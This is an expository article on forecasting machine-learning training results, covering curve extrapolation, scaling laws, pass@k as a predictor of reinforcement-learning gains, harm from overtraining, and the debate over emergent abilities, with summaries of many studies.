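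In comparisons of batch sizes, *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) found that for most of training, extrapolation was a better strategy than picking the current leader, although picking the leader worked well very early.

The formulas usually assume that more training always helps, but by less and less. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested a version of this assumption using curves that show how error changes with the amount of training data, not with training time. Their database covers 28 methods and 265 datasets. On the 72 most carefully chosen datasets, about 14% of the curves had a point where error rose with more data or where improvement sped up instead of slowing down. The figure was 8% in an older database with fewer points per curve. The researchers used a 5% significance level, so up to 5 percentage points of either figure could be false alarms.

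In about 7% of the curves, the error began to rise and had not recovered by the end. Under 2% of the curves for decision trees behaved badly, compared with 28% for a simple neural network and 58% for one type of support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. Putting the input data on a standard scale mostly fixed the problem for the neural network but not for the support vector machine.

Ill-behaved curves were harder to extrapolate because a power law typically fitted them far less well. Yan and colleagues also ran successive halving on two groups of five methods. It almost always picked the best or second-best method in the group whose curves rarely crossed, but did so less often in the group whose curves crossed frequently.

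The 14% comes mostly from older methods run with default settings on fairly small tables of data, so it isn't an estimate for language models. Well-behaved curves can also cross. The two in the worked example do, even though both rise steadily and flatten out as the formulas assume.

### How early one can estimate the ceiling

The beginning of an S-curve contains almost no information about its ceiling. If a run starts at zero with a steepness of 1, its pass rate while $C$ is far below the midpoint is approximately

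$$R(C)\approx\frac{A}{C_{\text{mid}}}\,C$$

so the early scores reveal the ratio of the ceiling to the midpoint but neither one separately. A run with a ceiling of 0.5 and a midpoint of 1,000 looks almost the same at first as one with a ceiling of 0.7 and a midpoint of 1,400. After 100 units, their pass rates are 0.045 and 0.047, a difference that a test of 1,000 questions couldn't detect. After 100,000 units, they are 0.50 and 0.69.

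The best-known evidence that early fits work is a 100,000 GPU-hour run by Khatri and colleagues. They fitted the S-curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the first 1,500 because early progress often follows a different pattern. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65. The choice of formula mattered a great deal. A power law fitted to the same data gave a ceiling of 1.0, which fell to 0.74 when they left out the first 5,000 hours, while the S-curve gave 0.645 in both cases.

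This is less impressive as a forecast of gains. According to the fitted curve, the run had already made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and would reach 98% by 100,000. A forecaster who expected no further improvement would have been wrong by 0.03 at most. In the other two long tests by Khatri and colleagues, about 90% of the gain had also happened before the forecast began. One test fitted a larger model's curve up to 16,000 hours and checked it at 45,000, and the other fitted the standard recipe's curve up to 8,000 hours and checked it at 16,000. These tests show that the S-curve has the right shape near the top, but not that anyone can find the ceiling from the steep part.

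Other researchers have also needed long stretches of data. The fits in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) used 71% of each run on average, and some unstable runs didn't follow an S-curve at all. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), only the 20-million-parameter models had begun to level off, so the researchers could estimate ceilings only for those. The larger models would have needed about ten times more compute per run. By contrast, in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), removing the last 30% of the main run lowered the estimated ceiling by only 1.6%. Its researchers still see such fits as a supplement to long runs, not a substitute.

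An S-curve can closely match a training run over the fitted range even if the curve's ceiling differs from the level the run would eventually reach. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves this for a simplified model of reinforcement learning.

Pretraining loss is easier to forecast. *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) found that one can generally estimate a model's final loss about a third of the way through training.

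### Forecasts from the first fifth of a run

The largest recent test is *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026). It covers 682 real training runs, and the forecasters saw the first 20% of each. The forecasters were curve-fitting programs and large language models. The language models also received the run's settings, a description of the experiment and parts of its code. Zhao and colleagues measured each forecast's skill by comparing it with repeating the last observed score. A skill of 0 means the forecast was no better than that, and 1 means it was perfect.

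| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve-fitting program |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Assorted public runs | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Fine-tuning (further training on examples) and pretraining mostly produce smooth loss curves, and a forecaster can predict much of the remaining gain from the first fifth of such a curve. Reward curves in reinforcement learning are much noisier, and curve-fitting alone was barely more accurate than using the last score as the forecast. Failures were the hardest to foresee. General-purpose monitors each caught fewer than half of the runs that later failed when allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs.

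A forecaster can predict curves inaccurately and still choose the right run, because being too optimistic about every run in a group by the same amount lowers its skill but doesn't change its ranking. Zhao and colleagues replayed ten groups of pretraining runs to see how well the forecasts would have guided a developer. If the developer had continued only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol expected to finish best, the gap between its final loss and the best in the group would have averaged no more than 1% of the group's range. To do as well by keeping the current leaders, the developer would have had to continue a quarter of the runs in one collection and half in the other. In fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, however, the forecasts were no better than keeping the leaders.

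In another test, the two strongest language models correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs that differed in one planned code change, while picking the current leader was right 46% of the time. But all 36 pairs involved the same change, which froze part of the model being trained after the part of the run the forecasters could see. The early curves couldn't have contained any information about the change, and anyone who knew that freezing would hurt would have ordered every pair correctly. The test does show that a forecaster should read the plan for the rest of the run as well as the curve.

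Zhao and colleagues also tested forecasts of gains, using AI agents that try to improve their score on a research task over many hours. For a single agent's attempt, no forecaster did better than assuming the score would stay the same. But when GPT-5.6 Sol saw the first fifth of every attempt at each task, its ranking of 100 tasks by remaining gain had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.54 for the best simpler method. The correlation rose from 0.42 with two attempts per task to 0.63 with eight, probably because averaging reduces the effect of luck. *EdgeBench* (2026) similarly found that, for agents working on 134 tasks, S-curves fitted better as the researchers averaged over more tasks.

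### From small models to large ones

Developers often compare recipes on small models and use the winner to train a large one. The ranking then has to hold as both model size and the amount of training increase. In the most thorough test, *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models, covering every combination of 25 text collections, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. For each of the 300 pairs of collections, they tested whether comparing small models predicts which collection gives the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

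Using roughly 2% of the compute, models with 150 million parameters ranked about 80% of the pairs of collections correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. That is very useful, but about 60 of the 300 pairs still came out in the wrong order. Some of these errors are harmless because the two collections are nearly equally good. On most tasks, the large model's accuracy had a standard deviation across seeds of up to 2 points for some collections.

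Results varied greatly between benchmarks. Very small models could predict the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, while the ranking on BoolQ was hardly predictable until the compute was close to that of the large model. Replacing accuracy with the average probability the model gave the correct answer often improved predictions from small models. On two programming benchmarks that were too hard for the small models, this raised the share of correct choices from barely above chance to about 80%. Close to the full compute budget, accuracy was usually the better guide. On two mathematics benchmarks, changing the measure for the small models didn't help.

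Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results from several small model sizes and extrapolating it. For the same compute, none led to better choices than ranking the models at one size. This is surprising, because a ranking at one size can't show whether two curves will cross at a larger one. Fitting a separate curve for every collection probably adds more error than it removes. Magnusson and colleagues saw the curves cross often, but found it hard to tell real crossings from noise.

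Curve fitting can still help when small models are very misleading. In *Predictable Scaling* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, it cut the error by 37% to 80% where the raw results from small models were worst. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that predicting benchmark accuracy directly from the training budget extrapolates better than predicting the loss first and then converting it to accuracy. But one of the eight methods Magnusson and colleagues tried also predicted accuracy directly, and it didn't lead to better choices between recipes.

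Some reversals come from how developers set up the comparison. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, a 2025 paper on small-scale tests of training data, shows that small changes in training settings can reverse which dataset looks better. Different datasets need different settings, so the paper recommends tuning the settings for each dataset, as a developer would for a large run, instead of using identical settings for all of them.

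Other reversals reflect a real effect of size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) is about how many times to repeat a limited amount of text in training. With text derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24 for a model with 35 million parameters. For a model with 80 million parameters, a little more than twice the size, 24 repetitions gave the lower loss, by 0.139 nats (the unit for loss calculated with natural logarithms).

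When the recipe stays the same, forecasts of loss can reach much further. The open-source project Marin trained a series of models called Delphi with one recipe and published a forecast of the largest model's loss before training it. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* reports that the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and took 1/300 of the compute of the full run. *Meta Models* (2026) later predicted the losses of the seven largest Delphi runs from 81 small ones, with an average error of 0.009 nats. The error was about 0.005 nats for the runs closest in size to the small ones and 0.032 for the largest.

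*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that the uncertainty from small errors in a scaling law's exponent grows with the logarithm of the distance a forecast extrapolates. For example, an error of 0.01 in the exponent changes the predicted avoidable loss by about 2% for a tenfold increase in compute and by about 6% for a 333-fold increase, the distance to the largest Delphi run. The forecast also depends on good settings. Lourie and colleagues tried to predict the loss of large models at any settings, and none of their formulas was as accurate as a scaling law for the best settings alone.

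Forecasts with an error of 0.03 nats can detect a difference as large as the one between 24 and 36 repetitions, but they can't separate two recipes that differ by 0.01 nats unless both forecasts are wrong in the same direction by nearly the same amount.

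## Ability that earlier scores do not show

A model's displayed performance is its current score on a test. Its reachable performance is the score it would get after a specified course of further training. Models with equal displayed performance can differ greatly in reachable performance, and therefore in how much they would gain from that training.

*PRIOR* (2026) compares three differently fine-tuned starting points for a model that answers questions about images with the help of tools. They scored 59%, 47% and 43% before reinforcement learning and 68%, 68% and 66% after it, so the lowest scorer gained 23 points and the highest only 8. Without tools, the three starting points had scored 60%, 62% and 64%, in the same order. The one that scored lowest with tools scored highest without them, so its low score mostly reflected poor tool use, which further training could fix.

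### Two models on the same puzzle

In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers with the four basic operations to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave two base models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning on these puzzles. The models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

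Even before reinforcement learning, Qwen's written reasoning showed four habits much more often than Llama's: checking results, backtracking (abandoning an approach that isn't working), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. The starting scores could not show this difference, because a wrong answer gets zero whether the model tried five combinations or only one.

To test whether the habits mattered, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display them, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama matched or outperformed Qwen. When they instead filled the solutions with placeholder text of the same length, Llama scored only about 30–35%, so longer answers alone didn't help. Solutions that displayed the habits but reached the wrong answer worked as well as correct ones.

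Because these solutions came from the same puzzle as the test, the researchers also tried more general training data. They continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text, rewritten to feature the four habits. After reinforcement learning, Llama again roughly matched Qwen. The same amount of mathematical text without the habits helped little.

This is strong evidence that the habits caused much of the gain on this puzzle, but weaker evidence about which habits matter, because every set of solutions with any of these habits included backtracking. We also can't tell from two models how well the frequency of backtracking would predict gains among twenty, and Llama might have caught up later, as some reinforcement-learning runs do after a slow start. But the result extends beyond one puzzle. *OctoThinker* (2025) reports that extra training on reasoning-heavy mathematical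 text closed Llama's gap with model families that respond well to reinforcement learning, across a range of mathematical tasks.

### High scores after fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, and often pick the version that scores best after fine-tuning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested this practice on hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. In one set of Llama-3-8B models, the score after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variance in the score after reinforcement learning.

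Repeating the same training examples many times and training on the shortest solutions both raised a model's score before reinforcement learning, but tended to reduce its later gain. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, a version trained on varied examples without repetition started 5 points below one trained on repeated examples and finished 5.9 points above it after reinforcement learning, so it gained about 11 points more. The shortest solutions are close to what the model would have written anyway. Models learn them quickly but learn less from them that is useful later.

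Fine-tuning can also make later reinforcement learning much more effective without producing a good score beforehand. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning alone reached 35% accuracy. Fine-tuning first on eight corrupted examples, which taught little besides the form of a solution, raised the final accuracy to 69%. Among the fine-tuned models, accuracy before reinforcement learning did not correlate significantly with accuracy afterwards. A review, *Primitives and Paths* (2026), accordingly recommends judging a checkpoint by its potential for further training as well as its immediate accuracy.

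Kang and colleagues found two better predictors. The first is loss on worked solutions held out from fine-tuning. When a model sees the same examples repeatedly, its test score can keep rising while its loss on the held-out solutions gets worse. Models with higher loss tended to gain less later. This comparison only works between models fine-tuned on the same kind of data, because otherwise part of the difference in loss reflects how closely each model's training data resembles the held-out solutions.

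### Success in k attempts

The second predictor is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and a model's score is the average over all the problems. Suppose two models take a test of ten problems. Model A always solves two of them and never solves the other eight. Model B has a 20% chance of solving each one.

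| Model | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 20% | 83% | Nearly 100% |

A and B would look the same on an ordinary test. But reinforcement learning could strengthen successes on all ten problems for B and on only two for A.

In practice nobody knows $p$. Researchers make $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of $k$ attempts would include a success:

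$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct answers in 10 attempts, the estimate for $k=3$ is $1-56/120$, or 53%. The measure takes a lot of computation for long tasks, because it requires at least $k$ attempts per problem. It is also useless for multiple-choice tests, because a model guessing at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 64 attempts.

Kang and colleagues ranked fine-tuned models by each predictor and compared the result with their ranking after reinforcement learning, using average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks. The rank correlations were:

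| Base model | What varied in fine-tuning | 1 attempt | Held-out loss | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Amount and repetition of data | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | Amount and repetition of data | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B | Choice of examples | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | Choice of examples | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Each row is based on only 10 to 17 models. With ten independent models, a correlation of 0.78 has a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 0.95. The researchers also left a third base model, Qwen3-4B, out of these tests because its final scores were similar however they fine-tuned it.

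Pass@k has failed as a predictor elsewhere. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, compared fine-tuning methods on logic puzzles. For one small Qwen model, the method with the best score before reinforcement learning had the worst score after it. Ranking the methods by pass@k with a large $k$ didn't always predict their order after reinforcement learning either.

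### How many successes are enough

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied the role of rare successes in a much simpler setting. They trained tiny language models on a game in which a key usually opens a chest. Sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works, so a good player tries the hammer after the key has failed a couple of times. During reinforcement learning, a model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing.

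What mattered was therefore the number of groups in which at least one attempt switched to the hammer and won. For $G$ groups of $N$ attempts, the expected number is

$$G\,[1-(1-p)^N]$$

where $p$ is the chance that a single attempt does this before training. In other words, it is the number of groups multiplied by pass@N for the new strategy. Across 400 runs, the chance of learning to switch was about one in ten when the expected number was 10, even when it was 35, and nine in ten when it was 80. Nearly every run learned to switch on all nine of the game's test rules or on none of them.

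Suppose a developer plans 1,000 groups of 8 attempts. On average, a model with $p=0.5\%$ would succeed at least once in 39 of the groups, and one with $p=0.1\%$ in 8. If the same thresholds applied, the first model would have about an even chance of learning the strategy, and the second less than a one-in-ten chance. Yet on a test of 200 problems, the strategy would succeed once on average for the first model and 0.2 times for the second, so both would probably look incapable of it.

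The thresholds changed with the learning rate and the size of the model, so the figure of 35 can't be assumed to hold for a large language model. The training budget mattered too. When the hammer was very rare in the models' original training games, no run learned to use it on the normal budget, but 15 of 20 did with four or eight times that budget. A forecast of reachable performance therefore has to specify how much training the model will get.

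There is also a theoretical case for looking at rare successes. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) concludes that the probability a pretrained model places on good answers determines whether methods such as generating many answers and keeping the best can succeed. Pretraining loss can be a poor guide to that probability.

### Final scores are easier to predict than gains

The correlations in Kang and colleagues' comparison are for final scores rather than gains. If final scores rise linearly with pass@64, then among models with equal pass@64, those with the lowest single-attempt scores should gain the most. This rule is plausible, but the correlation between its predictions and actual gains could be much lower than 0.9.

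*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared how well gains and final accuracy can be predicted for individual problems, instead of for models. It used 18 differently post-trained versions of two 1.5-billion-parameter base models, and competition problems that the base models solved less than about 10% of the time. Versions of the same base model largely improved on the same problems, so there was a consistent pattern to predict. The best signals available before training explained 54% and 58% of the predictable variance in final accuracy for the two base models, but only 30% and 24% of the predictable variance in gains.

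The base model's own pass rate was only weakly correlated with the gain, at 0.19 and 0.29. Gains on the same problems in an earlier version of the same base model were a better predictor, correlating at 0.52 and 0.34 with the gains in a new version. Part of this correlation was an artefact, because both gains subtract the same noisy estimate of the base model's pass rate. With separate estimates, the correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28. Between the two base models, gains correlated at only 0.25.

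A larger model with a higher score doesn't necessarily gain more, either. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on the same text and then applied reinforcement learning. The larger model scored higher on hard mathematics problems both before and after reinforcement learning, but it gained no more than the smaller one. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining substantially increased its gain.

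They also applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints of the smaller model. When applied to a checkpoint trained on only 4 billion of the planned 50 billion tokens, it raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 2% to 18%. The 18% leaves out some seeds for which reinforcement learning failed, so the expected gain from such an early checkpoint was smaller.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or only makes a model use those it has. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) supports the second view, citing evidence that base models catch up with their trained versions when both get many attempts. Bansal and colleagues found this pattern only when fine-tuning came before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model raised pass@32 as well as pass@1, so a forecaster shouldn't treat a base model's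 pass@k as the limit of what it can achieve after training.

### More pretraining, worse results after tuning

A model with a better earlier score sometimes ends up worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. The model's benchmark scores rose throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did about 3% worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% worse on the science questions of ARC.

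Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more fragile. When they added the same amount of random noise to the parameters of much smaller models, loss rose more in those pretrained for longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Extra pretraining improves the base model by less and less, while the damage from later changes keeps growing, so eventually the damage outweighs the improvement.

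They proved a version of this for a simple linear network that learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Learning one more pattern of strength $\sigma$ changes the loss after noise by at least

$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma)\,\sigma$$

where $d$ is the width of the network and $\gamma$ the size of the noise. The $\sigma^2$ part is the improvement from knowing the pattern, and the rest is the new damage that noise can do. Once the remaining patterns are weaker than $2d\gamma^2$, every further one makes the noisy network worse.

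One weakness of the OLMo-1B comparison is that the learning rate was falling during pretraining, so the later checkpoint also had a lower learning rate. The experiments on smaller models avoided this by lowering the rate to zero in every run, and the effect still appeared. But longer runs also spend more steps at low rates. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that the falling rate makes the model fragile by leading it to parameter values around which the loss rises steeply.

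How much a model forgets also depends on the fine-tuning method. Rofin and colleagues found that models forgot less with a low learning rate, though Springer and colleagues warn that a low rate can also limit what a model learns. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026), mixing in pretraining text or switching gradually to the new training objective reduced forgetting. A disappointing result after fine-tuning may therefore be due more to the tuning than to the base model.

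Other kinds of further training show a similar pattern. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025), based on more than 450 runs, reports that base models gain less from a second round of pretraining when the first was very long. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied two pretraining settings and found that the best model before fine-tuning wasn't always the best afterwards.

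### Fine-tuning to reveal a capability early

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used further training as a forecasting tool in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They studied tasks on which weak models do no better than chance, and found that fine-tuning on the task raised some of these models above chance. With more fine-tuning data, still weaker models began to improve.

They described the score of a model with pretraining loss $L$ after fine-tuning on $D$ examples as

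$$A\max(E(D)-L,\,0)+B,\qquad E(D)=k(\ln D)^{\alpha}+C$$

where $B$ is roughly the chance score and $E(D)$ is the loss at which improvement begins. They estimated the constants from checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model, then set $D$ to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gave a forecast of when models would improve without fine-tuning, which they checked against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

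All four forecasts were within 0.1 nats of the point where improvement actually started. When the researchers removed the strongest checkpoints from the data, they could still forecast that point on MMLU and GSM8K using models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it, and on the other two benchmarks with about half. That is a short lead for anyone planning years ahead. The method also needs training examples for the task, and it doesn't predict how large the improvement will be.

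Later researchers got similar information by giving the weak models hints instead of retraining them, as van Adrichem and colleagues did. Others looked at how fine-tuning changes the effect of reinforcement learning. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model's scores before reinforcement learning rose only moderately between 1,000 and 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, but its scores after reinforcement learning rose sharply.

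### Small models and narrow tasks

These results may not generalize, because the models are tiny by current standards and most of the tasks are puzzles or mathematics. Larger models may already have the habits that Llama-3.2-3B lacked. Gandhi and colleagues found more of them in Llama-3.1-70B, although it still did little backtracking. Springer and colleagues saw no harm from longer pretraining in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, at least up to 3 trillion tokens.

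The larger OLMo model may not have been trained long enough to show the problem. At 3 trillion tokens, it had been trained on about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas the problem appeared in the smaller model at about 2,500. If the threshold grows in proportion to model size, the larger model wouldn't reach it until about 17 trillion tokens.

*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) also provides some evidence from a larger model, with 30 billion parameters. It describes reinforcement learning started after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the model's fine-tuning data. Training eventually collapsed from the 1-pass and 16-pass checkpoints, even though the 16-pass checkpoint had a higher score than the 8-pass one. The researchers used pass@k and the length of the model's answers to choose the 8-pass checkpoint.

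At the largest scale, leading models have made big gains through later training during a period when pretraining loss barely moved, so hidden potential is unlikely to be limited to small models. The specific predictors are much less certain to carry over to large models, since even Qwen3-4B behaved differently from the other two models in the same study. A developer can check them with a few short reinforcement-learning runs from different checkpoints. Outsiders usually can't, because they get access to a leading model only after its later training, when much of the gain has already happened.

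## Sudden gains: real jumps, scoring artefacts and chance

A task can look hopeless for several sizes of model and then become easy at the next size. A gain far larger than the earlier trend implies, reached over a short stretch of scale, training or time, is a jump. On a chart with one model per size, three different events can produce the same picture:

- The ability itself improved suddenly. For example, models above a certain size might be able to carry out a method of addition that smaller models can't.
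- The ability improved steadily, but the test gave credit only for perfect answers, so most of the improvement didn't show.
- Learning the skill depended partly on luck. The larger model learned it and the smaller one didn't, but with other seeds it could have been the other way round.

A developer can tell these apart by re-scoring the old answers and by training new models:

| What happened | Same answers, with partial credit | Original scoring, new seeds |
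|---|---|---|
| Sudden improvement at a fixed size | Still a jump | A jump at the same size |
| All-or-nothing scoring | A smooth rise | A jump at the same size |
| Luck in training | Still a jump | Jumps at different sizes, or none |

Re-scoring is easy if the answers are available, but training many copies of a large model is so expensive that most published charts show a single run at each size. A jump can have more than one explanation. For example, a lucky run has learned the skill, so its jump is a real improvement that happened at an unpredictable model size.

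### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They conclude that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted such abilities. In one of their examples, a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero while training compute rose by several factors of ten, then did much better at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion. The threshold therefore depended on more than the task, and Wei and colleagues note that better training data might lower it.

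A flat record can also mislead experts. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when shown one example. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute, later beat guessing without the architectural changes they had proposed.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If an answer has $L$ steps, a model gets each one right with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, then the chance of a perfect answer is $p^L$. For an answer with 20 steps:

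| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Perfect answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.98 | 0.4 | 67% |

Accuracy per step rises by 10 points and then by 8, but the share of perfect answers rises by 11 points and then by 55. Small tests make the change look even more abrupt. On a test of 100 questions, the first model has a 31% chance of scoring zero. A model with an accuracy of 0.7 per step would average one perfect answer in about 1,250 questions.

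Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they counted how many digits needed correcting, instead of requiring the whole answer to be right, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also created artificial jumps in image classifiers' scores by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a set correctly.

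Wei and colleagues had already raised the problem of strict scoring, but thought it didn't fully explain the jumps because they also occurred on multiple-choice tests, where an answer has only one step. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring is all-or-nothing too. On a question with two options, a model that moves from 49% to 51% confidence in the right one goes from no credit to full credit. LaMDA's jumps on several multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer's team used the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities.

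More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules, multiple choice and exact match. Schaeffer and colleagues could re-score only the models whose outputs they had, so they did not show that 92% were artefacts. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric, but the paper claims only that some of the jumps appear to be artefacts and says that language models may still have real emergent abilities.

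*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored checkpoints on the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU and C-Eval using the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer. Both measures still began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a certain level, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain the delayed improvement on these two benchmarks. However, improvement that starts at a clear point isn't necessarily sudden.

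*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect real thresholds. It describes a retrieval problem that a model can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. Changing the scoring wouldn't remove this limit. But we can't infer from one such problem how many jumps on ordinary benchmarks have the same cause.

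### Forecasting a strict score

If a smooth measure underlies a strict score, a forecaster can predict the smooth measure and convert it to the strict score. This works better than extrapolating the strict score directly, but the conversion magnifies errors. Suppose a task has 20 steps and accuracy per step has risen from 0.8 to 0.9, which halves the error rate. A forecaster who expects the error rate to halve again would predict accuracy of 0.95 per step, and therefore $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, perfect answers. If accuracy per step actually reaches 0.98, 67% of answers will be perfect. The forecast per step is then wrong by 3 percentage points, while the forecast of perfect answers is wrong by 31.

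When a task has no natural partial credit, a forecaster can instead try to measure very low success rates precisely. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method called PassUntil that measures them precisely enough to predict success on individual problems from small models.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks sudden under one score and gradual under another. For a forecaster, that question matters less than choosing the score that suits the purpose, as with the choice between percentage points and log-odds. For example, someone who needs all 20 steps of a calculation to be right needs a forecast of the strict score, which counts an answer only if every step is right.

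### Different seeds, different results

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested the role of luck by training hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed. In one experiment, they trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results had two peaks because some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others had not.

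The most common score jumped from low to high at a particular size, but the share of models scoring above 20% and the average score of those models mostly rose gradually. The main exception was the step from two layers to three, when successful models first appeared in large numbers. Zhao and colleagues take three layers as the minimum needed to learn the skill. Most models succeeded only at still larger sizes, so having enough layers didn't guarantee that a model would learn it.

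Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, which changes smoothly as a model improves. The results still fell into two groups, so strict scoring didn't cause the two peaks.

They found something similar in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values, then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture:

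| Share of MMLU questions in the mixture | Scores on MMLU |
|---|---|
| 5% | Nearly all models close to 0% |
| 10% | One group close to 0%, another at 25% or more |
| More than 20% | All models around 25% or more |

Guessing on MMLU earns 25%, so a model close to 0% hasn't learned to answer in the required form. The jump was therefore mainly in following the test's format, not in knowledge of law or chemistry. With the 10% mixture, all the larger models, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored around 25% or more, as we would expect if size raises the chance of success.

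The two groups were also visible in the models' loss on MMLU answers, but the distribution of their training losses had only one peak, so a forecaster who looked only at training loss would have seen no sign of the split.

This experiment shows that otherwise identical language models can succeed or fail by chance. We can't infer from it how often this happens in full-scale training, because Zhao and colleagues randomised only the last layers and deliberately used too little data to restore the original model's score. Results in the chest-and-hammer game were also all-or-nothing, but the models were tiny.

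### When the luck happens

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the moment in training when a model learns a skill. They examined Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints, using ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In their main task, the model receives a sequence, then the same sequence without its last token, and has to supply that token.

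Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models at 160 million parameters did, as did all ten at 410 million. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but models of the same size learned it at very different times. In each successful run, the probability of the correct token stayed very small and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run. Because the probability is a continuous measure, strict scoring can't explain the jump.

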